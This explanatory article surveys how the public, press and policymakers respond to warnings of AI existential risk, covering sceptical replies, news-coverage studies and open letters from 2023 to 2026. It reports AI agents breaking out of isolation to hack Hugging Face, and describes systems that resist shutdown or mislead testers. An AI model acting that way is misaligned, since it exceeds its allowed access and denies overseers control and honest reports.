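# How the Public, the Press and Policymakers Respond to Warnings about AI Risk

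## What the warnings say and the main sceptical replies

AI safety messaging means public statements meant to persuade people that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause severe harm and that something should be done about it. The most serious warnings concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For decades, philosophers and computer scientists argued about this risk mostly among themselves. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and AI company staff have taken the argument to newspapers, parliaments and television audiences. Many of the people they reached had never heard it before, and some suspected they were being deceived.

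### The warning in three steps

The central claim in the dispute is much more specific than "AI is dangerous". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) sets it out in a few pages, which *Science* published in May 2024. People listened partly because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work behind today's AI.

The argument starts from the claim that AI may soon exceed human abilities. Companies are racing to build systems that match or beat people at most cognitive work, and Bengio and colleagues see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They think such systems could plausibly arrive in this decade or the next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how progress could then accelerate. AI systems already write most of the code inside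 the companies that build them. If they take over the rest of the research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and years of progress might fit into months. The end point would be superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and list several possible obstacles to this acceleration, including diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power.

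The next concern is that nobody can yet guarantee control over such systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says, "We do not yet know how to control highly advanced AI systems." Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward never captures everything they want, and the training never covers every situation the system will meet. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and then could not eat. The mistake may be hard to correct afterwards. A system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to keep running, since it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A very capable system may also give its testers false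 but convincing answers.

The last step is that competition discourages caution. A company that stops to check its system may lose to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies, governments and militaries to hand decisions to AI and cut back on expensive human checks. Chan and colleagues also worry that states might threaten or strike a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive lead.

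Together, these steps could lead to an irreversible loss of control, with extinction as the worst case. But loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that computer viruses have long spread beyond anyone's power to recall them, yet have not brought down the internet. It adds that researchers have described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". Much of the serious scepticism concerns the link between the two.

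### Misuse and present harms

Two other kinds of warning often accompany this one. Warnings about misuse concern people who use AI as a weapon. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who took an AI system built to design medicines and got it to propose thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The system stayed under human control and did what its users asked. Warnings about present harms concern damage that critics say AI already causes, such as fraud, bias, job losses, the copying of creative work and the burdens of data centres.

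The contents page of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, labour market effects and loss of control. A reader can consistently doubt only loss of control, or accept all eight and doubt that any of them ends in extinction. Marcus (2026) takes roughly the second position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that AI is already doing harm and many of the risks are real, but that extinction by 2030 is a fantasy.

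Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. So when a senator or a poll respondent calls AI dangerous, it is often unclear which danger they mean.

### Who warns, and who listens

The mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway cycle of machine self-improvement in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the danger at book length in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Stephen Hawking publicly endorsed the warning. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022 before ChatGPT's release, already worried that vivid stories about superintelligence might draw attention from more pressing matters. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, letting the public try a machine that wrote fluent prose. Within a year, open letters on the subject had appeared, Hinton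 had left Google to speak freely, and the question had reached what *Big bang, low bar* calls "some surprising tables", including those of the White House and 10 Downing Street. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The people who issue the warnings fall into four loose groups: academics such as Bengio; nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; company leaders such as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; and departing staff such as Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. Amodei published a 38-page essay in January 2026 that warned of civilisation-level damage from the kind of technology his company sells, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The groups overlap. For example, Chan's co-authors include professors as well as employees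 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Warnings about AI risk reach reporters, legislators, officials and the general public. Reporters usually come first, because they choose whom to treat as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* takes up the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that reporters too readily believe people inside the industry, whether they praise AI or fear it, while ignoring outside critics or putting them in a "sceptics box".

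### Five replies

Sceptics have five main replies and often make several at once. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) combines two of them under the label criti-hype, which means criticism that accepts and spreads technology makers' exaggerated claims about the power of their products. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits the word to Lee Vinsel. It is useful to consider the replies separately because different evidence bears on each.

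**The warning distracts from present harms.** On this view, attention is limited, so the time newspapers and parliaments spend on extinction leaves less for bias and fraud. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in 2023. A House of Lords committee was milder, calling the apocalyptic fears exaggerated without ruling out catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about extinction made participants think AI more capable of catastrophe but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. One experiment suggested that the headlines made participants think those harms would be less serious, but a later, larger experiment did not reproduce the result. These findings are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but institutions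 may behave differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question. Counting research grants or committee hours before and after a wave of warnings would be a better test of the effect on institutions.

**The warning is advertising.** On this view, warnings that AI could end the world help sell it by making it sound powerful. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that if customers think AI can wipe out civilisation, they will trust it with their email. A marketing plan that recommended talk of extinction would be strong evidence for this reply. Rising investment is weak evidence because, as Swoboda and colleagues note, ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the alarm. Warnings that cost companies money count against the reply. Big Technology's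 *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes this argument about September 2026, when politicians responded to the warnings with calls for hearings and pauses just as the leading companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

**The warning is a bid for regulatory capture.** Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the firms they should restrain, often by keeping out smaller rivals. On this view, large AI companies frighten legislators into passing rules that only large companies can afford, a way to "regulate your competitors out of existence", as *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all* puts it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a subtler version, in which a company calls loudly for rules about future dangers and thereby avoids rules about the products it sells today. Bills and lobbying records can help test the charge. It would be supported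 by licence fees that a start-up cannot pay, and weakened by exemptions for small developers or by lobbying against a bill by the companies that issue warnings. The published demands are mixed. Bengio and colleagues want scrutiny to focus on the few most powerful systems and to spare small models and academic research, but they also want governments to be ready to license the most capable future systems.

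**The warning comes from a funded network.** Many of the organisations that warn about AI take money from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available. If a dozen institutes share a few donors and a common outlook, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Grant records could support this objection, especially if they showed that groups changed their position after receiving the money. Examples of people who reached the same view without the money, or before receiving it, would weaken the objection.

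**The warning is speculation without evidence.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case for this reply in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can price car insurance because plenty of similar drivers have crashed. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a deadly asteroid from physics and from thousands of smaller impacts. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no settled theory, so the percentages people quote are, in their words, "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument changed few minds. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that people who state probabilities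 at least leave a record that others can check.

Failed dated predictions would support the sceptics, as would a long run of increasingly capable systems that stay within bounds. Systems that break their bounds support the other side. Chan and colleagues cite the incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, told to work in isolation on security tests, coordinated with one another and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that present systems can act outside their instructions, but not that such behaviour leads to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves admit that concrete evidence of extinction risk may arrive too late to use.

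### Effects, motives and truth

Of the sceptical replies, only the charge of speculation bears on whether the warnings are true, and it does not refute them, because a risk that nobody can measure may still be large. The charges of hype, regulatory capture and a funded network are claims about why people give warnings. Even a leaked email proving that a chief executive had talked of extinction purely to raise the share price would not change how dangerous AI is. The charge of distraction concerns the effect of a warning, which can crowd out other subjects whether or not it is true.

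Serazio allows that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement even when the danger is real. *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all* also grants that the people giving the warnings are sincere.

A speaker's motives matter because most people cannot check a claim about superintelligence and have to rely on someone who seems to know. A financial stake is a fair reason to trust that person less and to examine the argument, but not to believe the opposite. The same applies to people who defend the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction charge is "largely unsupported", but one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so their conclusion has to rest on their reasons rather than their authority.

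### Framing, agenda setting and salience

How people respond to a warning depends partly on its frame, which is the account's choice of what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. One reporter could present the Hugging Face break-in as machines slipping out of human control, which suggests a pause, while another could present it as a company securing its experiments badly, which suggests a lawsuit. An investor might mainly notice how capable the agents were. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses the sociologists' term "framing contests" for the struggle over which version prevails, and counts the choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up among the main contests. People also use labels to attack the other side. "Doomer" is a usually hostile word for someone who thinks AI is likely to end in catastrophe, while an accelerationist thinks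 faster development does more good than harm and opposes slowing it.

Agenda setting is a different kind of influence, in which news organisations affect which issues people think are important, whatever opinion people form about them, by covering some heavily and others hardly at all. Coverage can rise and fall even when the argument has not changed. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described the fear of 2023 as something the public had moved on from, but six months later it was front-page news again.

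The last distinction is between concern and salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, and salience is how much the issue weighs with them when nobody has prompted them. A voter called Ruth might honestly tell a pollster that she is "very worried" that AI could threaten humanity. The next week, another pollster asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list, and she says the price of food. In November she votes for the candidate who promises to bring prices down, without knowing what either candidate thinks about AI. Her concern about AI is high, but its salience is low. A campaigner who saw only her first answer would count her as a supporter, while a politician who saw only the second would conclude that AI can wait. The risk ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected resemble Ruth's first answer, because the researchers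 raised the subject themselves. An experiment of that kind can show that a message makes people more worried without showing that it would change how they vote.

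## What studies of news coverage have counted

Most people who hear a warning about AI hear it through the news, so its reach depends on how often journalists report it and what they print alongside it. Some critics complain that journalists spread panic about AI, while others complain that journalists repeat the industry's promotion. Researchers have counted enough articles to test both complaints, at least for the years up to 2024.

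### Panic or promotion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, has complained of panic about AI since the spring of 2023. "Instead of out-of-control AI, we have out-of-control panic," she wrote in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Headlines about psycho chatbots amused her in tabloids, which are known for such stories, but she objected to alarm in the prestige press. *The New York Times* had published an essay warning that AI "will master us", and *TIME* a call by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres. She also quotes Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, who says that people who write this way almost never discuss what their proposals would cost.

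In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt attributes the alarm in news coverage to what readers choose to read. A *Guardian* journalist reported that his article on the worst outcomes of AI had drawn five times as many readers as the one on the best outcomes. Ian Hogarth's essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

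Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, asks why news organisations hype AI in every "AI summer", the field's term for a period of high expectations, without looking up what they wrote in the last one. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, quotes her and largely agrees in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Researchers at the institute had examined British coverage in 2018. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles they read were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

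Nielsen also cites a review of 30 earlier studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors. Most found that coverage had risen steeply, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nearly all the research he draws on predates the boom that followed ChatGPT, so it mainly describes the press before warnings of extinction reached a general audience. He concedes that early work on British headlines about ChatGPT is closer to Weiss-Blatt's account.

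The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because one is about tone and the other about sources. A newspaper that quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the chance of "lights out for all of us" is both following the industry's lead and frightening its readers. Weiss-Blatt recognizes this overlap in the Techdirt piece, where she calls Altman's talk of danger a marketing strategy.

### The counts

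Three recent studies allow a better test. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined three leading American dailies in the year before ChatGPT. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared six countries more closely.

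| Study | Outlets | Period | Articles | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* | July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 | Three graduate students, by hand |
| Allaham and colleagues, global study | 168 news sites in 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | 42,853 about AI, of which 16,312 reported harms | GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, tested against human coders |
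| Allaham and colleagues, six-country study | 115 news sites in the US, UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa | January 2022 to October 2024 | 31,252 about AI, of which 12,385 reported harms | GPT-4o, tested against human coders |

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

The global study comes closest to an answer. Allaham and colleagues searched a database of world news for 41 AI-related keywords and kept the articles from established national English-language outlets. GPT-4o then listed every harm each article mentioned and sorted the harms into categories. The existential risk category covered human extinction, loss of control over AI and AI that works against human interests. It appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.24 per cent of those that reported any harm and 2.8 per cent of all the articles about AI.

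Some other harms were far more common. Half of the articles that reported harms mentioned societal ones, such as lost jobs or political deception, and a third mentioned legal ones, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy. Environmental harm was the least common, at under 2 per cent.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on a sample of 1,060 harms and judged about 15 per cent of the model's choices plainly wrong. They dropped the categories it handled worst but kept existential risk because the model had caught at least 70 per cent of the cases the humans found. The true share could therefore differ noticeably from 7 per cent, but an error of that size would not make extinction a leading theme.

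The subject was even rarer before ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues found a threat to humanity's existence in only "a few articles" out of 208, and fear of mass job losses in five. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used it tended to criticise it as hype. A broader category, for unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control, included 9 per cent of the articles. Vicsek and colleagues think coverage after ChatGPT amplified the catastrophic theme, but their sample ends too early to show this.

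These figures are strong evidence against the claim that extinction dominated the news. In support of her complaint, Weiss-Blatt quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, among others, who spoke of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. Diakopoulos also co-wrote the study that put existential risk at 7 per cent.

A narrower version of her complaint could still be right. The 7 per cent is an average over 34 months, the first eleven of which came before ChatGPT, so a burst of alarm in the spring of 2023 would barely raise it. Monthly figures would be a much better test of a panic, which is by definition temporary.

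The average also gives every article the same weight. In June 2023 *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, and a count of articles would treat that issue's main story the same as an item with one line about extinction near the bottom. If articles about extinction generally drew five times as many readers as other articles about AI, as the *Guardian* journalist's worst-case piece did compared with its cheerful companion, 2.8 per cent of the articles would account for about an eighth of the reading. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds beyond that one pair, and an eighth is still a minority, though a much more noticeable one.

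### Whom journalists quote

The complaint that coverage is promotional has more support from studies of sources than from studies of tone. Vicsek and colleagues found people from companies in 155 of the 208 articles they studied and experts from outside companies in 134. Politicians and officials appeared in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in eight.

The tone of articles varied greatly with their sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product described, 71 per cent presented its benefits as outweighing its drawbacks, compared with 12 per cent of those that cited nobody with a stake. University researchers who were building the systems were also noticeably positive about them. This fits Gebru's complaint, but it doesn't prove that the quotations caused the praise. An article's topic could explain both, since a report on a new product will naturally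 quote its maker and explain what the product does, while a report on a wrongful arrest will quote neither the maker nor other supporters of the software.

Reporters also supplied criticism themselves, so about a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties still focused mainly on drawbacks. The share was 38 per cent in *The New York Times* and 7 per cent in *The Wall Street Journal*.

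Few articles hyped AI by promising a revolution, and those that did usually limited the promise to a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry. More articles described AI as falling short of earlier promises. As one example of this disappointment, Vicsek and colleagues quote an opinion piece that Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote for *The Washington Post* in June 2022, which urged the media to stop falling for "seemingly magical AI systems". They therefore counted a complaint about hype in the press as evidence that such hype was scarce.

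None of these three studies measures whom journalists quote on existential risk in particular. This is a serious gap because several of the sceptical replies depend on who is quoted. The charge that the warnings are advertising matters more if readers hear about extinction mostly from chief executives, and the charge that a funded network promotes them matters more if readers hear about it mostly from campaigners. A researcher could start by recording who is quoted in the 1,180 or so articles in the global study.

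### Left and right in the United States

In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues sorted nearly 8,000 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse of AI appeared in 43 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36 per cent of those from left-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of right-wing articles and 25 per cent of left-wing ones. Economic and environmental harm was more common in left-wing articles, appearing in 37 per cent of them and 26 per cent of right-wing ones.

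Right-wing and left-wing outlets differed more than the percentages suggest, because they often meant opposite things by the same harm. Right-wing outlets that covered discrimination complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about an eight-months-pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because facial recognition had matched her to a carjacker. The totals alone could mislead a campaigner into thinking that the right cares more about AI discrimination than the left does.

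Left-wing and right-wing outlets also differed in how they covered the safety of AI systems. Left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily, while right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that could cause mass harm or wipe out humanity. In the global study, existential risk likewise appeared more often in right-wing outlets' articles on harms (9.1 per cent) than in those from left-wing outlets (6.8 per cent).

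I would be wrong to call this the view of the American right, however.

 

Five websites, led by Hot Air and NewsBusters, supplied about 430 of the roughly 460 articles in the right-wing group, while Fox Business counted as centre-right.

### Why similar articles lead to opposite conclusions

The mix of outlets alone can determine whether coverage looks positive or negative. Vicsek and colleagues report that benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles they studied and costs in 37 per cent. But *The Wall Street Journal*, by far the most favourable of the three papers, supplied 100 of the 208 articles. If each paper counts equally, benefits lead by only 42 per cent to 40. Without the *Journal*, costs lead by 46 per cent to 34.

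How broadly a study defines a category matters just as much. In the six-country study, a fifth of the American articles on harms fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". In the global study, existential risk appeared in 6.7 per cent of the North American articles on harms. The same researchers used the same database and the same months for both studies, so the threefold gap comes largely from the definitions. The wider category includes AI that pursues its own goals, but also software that works badly or that nobody can explain, so the larger figure would greatly overstate the share of coverage about AI escaping human control.

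A study's search terms affect the total number of articles from which it calculates each topic's share. The terms for the six-country study include "driverless car", "virtual reality" and "speech recognition". Articles on those subjects seldom mention extinction, so they lower its share. The terms also include "deepfake" and "predictive policing", which bring in articles about present harms. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified for that study, because of paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links. A sample like that could easily miss even a widely read essay in the *Financial Times*.

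Researchers coding the tone of news coverage can classify the same article differently and all be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a newspaper article about a new OpenAI model has a headline quoting the chief executive's fear that AI could one day destroy humanity. The next fifteen paragraphs describe how well the model writes code, and everyone the reporter quotes works for OpenAI. A researcher who codes headlines will record a warning. One who weighs benefits against costs in the full text will record a favourable article, one who counts sources will record an industry-led article, and one who lists harms will record existential risk.

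In a Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt cites a study of British headlines in early 2023, which found that only 13 per cent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other headlines did not necessarily predict doom, and headlines are usually more dramatic than the articles beneath them.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who doubt that hype is the right thing to look for, studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's announcement of their findings, all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. The researchers call this coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the outcome and journalists also take part. All three newspapers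 often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

On this account, an enthusiastic article and a frightening one can share the assumption that AI is coming whatever anyone does. Magalhães argues that this assumption served the interests of the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for resistance. The account plausibly reconciles the two complaints, but the announcement gives no percentages to show how often the papers wrote this way.

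All these samples end by October 2024, before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the front-page warnings of that September, so the 7 per cent may be badly out of date. Applying the same keywords and categories to newer articles, month by month, would show how much the share has changed.

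## Open letters from 2023 to 2026 and the charge of distraction

Three-year averages don't show the weeks when warnings about AI were big news, and several of those weeks began with an open letter. Four letters stand out. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence about extinction. The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, and employees of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026.

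A precise demand in an open letter gives a government something to act on, but people who agree with only most of it may refuse to sign. A vague demand keeps those people but leaves the government to guess what they want.

| Letter | Length | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | About 600 words | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 by August 2026 |
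| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | 22 words | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 350 at launch |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | 30 words | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 by August 2026 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | About 160 words | US support for international work on tools to slow AI development | 1,324 by early August 2026 |

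Vague demands help a letter attract people with more at stake than most of the public, such as the head of an AI company. The two boldest demands drew by far the most names, but the Future of Life Institute let the general public sign those letters, and most members of the public lose nothing by signing.

### A six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools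 of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

The letter gave no measure for deciding which systems were more powerful than GPT-4, such as test scores or the amount of computing used in training. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that this threshold was unclear. Within days the institute had to explain, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

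When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some later signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began verifying new signatories. No government imposed a moratorium.

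The sharpest reply came from researchers whose work the letter cites. Its first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell on the harms of large language models. The four replied on 31 March through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. In the DAIR statement (2023), they accused the letter's drafters of "fearmongering and AI hype" that steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wanted the discussion to address the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that talk of digital minds shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers,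 artists and immigrants who face automated border controls, to have a say.

The four researchers went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Near the beginning, it includes questions about whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and the researchers endorsed its call for watermarks. They were right that it contains nothing about exploited workers or stolen data. They also said the positive coverage of the letter dismayed them, though the Reuters and PC Gamer stories both led with the researchers who rejected the letter.

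### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's statement asked for much less. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that listing 30 interventions would have diluted the message (Columbia Journalism Review, *Q&A*, 2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

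The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* to make severe concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts share them, according to the preamble. It achieved the second aim. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a serving congressman, Ted Lieu. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. It also quoted Hendrycks on present problems such as misinformation, which the one-sentence statement does not mention.

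The sentence required nothing of anyone in particular, so a chief executive could sign it and keep building AI. Journalists noticed this, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology they feared so gravely, and suggested that it might be time to slow down. She quoted Bender, who thought the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

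This was awkward coming from the *Bulletin*, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945 to warn the world about the atomic bombs they had helped build. Columbia Journalism Review asked its editor, John Mecklin, whether AI developers who raised the alarm were any different from those founders. Mecklin said he saw no inconsistency, since the *Bulletin* had always published conflicting views, and that Goudarzi had merely noted existing problems and what some observers suspected. But she also voiced some of the suspicion as her own. Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start managing the technology. He also pointed to an article that the *Bulletin*'s chief executive had co-written for *Newsweek*, headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century".

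Other publications were more hostile. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a week after *Nature*'s editorial, the *Washington Post* ran an article whose sources thought the claims "closer to a religion than research". Governments were more receptive, and the president of the European Commission raised the subject in the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit that November.

### A prohibition with two conditions

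On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. The institute soon claimed almost 65,000.

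This time the organisers had sought signatories well beyond computer science. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. Prince Harry and Meghan, who also signed, led Transformer's story, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not named in the institute's announcements, although some researchers at all three companies had signed.

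The announcement included two different interpretations of the 30-word statement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The wording supports both readings because it calls for a "prohibition" but attaches conditions. The text does not specify how to measure scientific consensus or who would decide that the public was willing, which presumably made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same sentence. No government had adopted the prohibition by October 2026.

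### A letter from inside the companies

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the pace of AI development might have to be adjusted to give society time to prepare.

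The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for humans to control, and that no company or country can risk slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called their language careful and "slightly vague".

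In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an enthusiastic endorsement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the letter's vagueness was deliberate. He praises the drafters for separating preparation from action, choosing "pace" over "pause", and not spelling out the threat to human existence. Signatories' comments show that the wording was acceptable to people who disagreed about slowing AI development. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want one, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

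Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the letter but said it played down the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean that month's security failures or the replacement of humanity by machines. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was somewhat or extremely likely to collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that far fewer people would have signed a letter with a blunter word such as "stop".

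The drafters kept impressive signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The mix of signatories had changed since 2023. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, for example, had signed the extinction statement as Berkeley professors, but in 2026 Dragan signed as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and Song as a vice-president of research at Meta.

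On the first evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's signed the letter, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, with staff totals from LinkedIn. These shares are too small to show the "strong consensus" in the industry that Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, described to Nolan. The other employees' silence doesn't show opposition, because many of them may never have seen the letter or may do jobs that have little to do with research.

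Some news outlets missed the distinction between preparing and slowing down. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) began by reporting that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. NBC's headline, which The AI Daily Brief lists with several others, correctly reported that the scientists had asked for tools.

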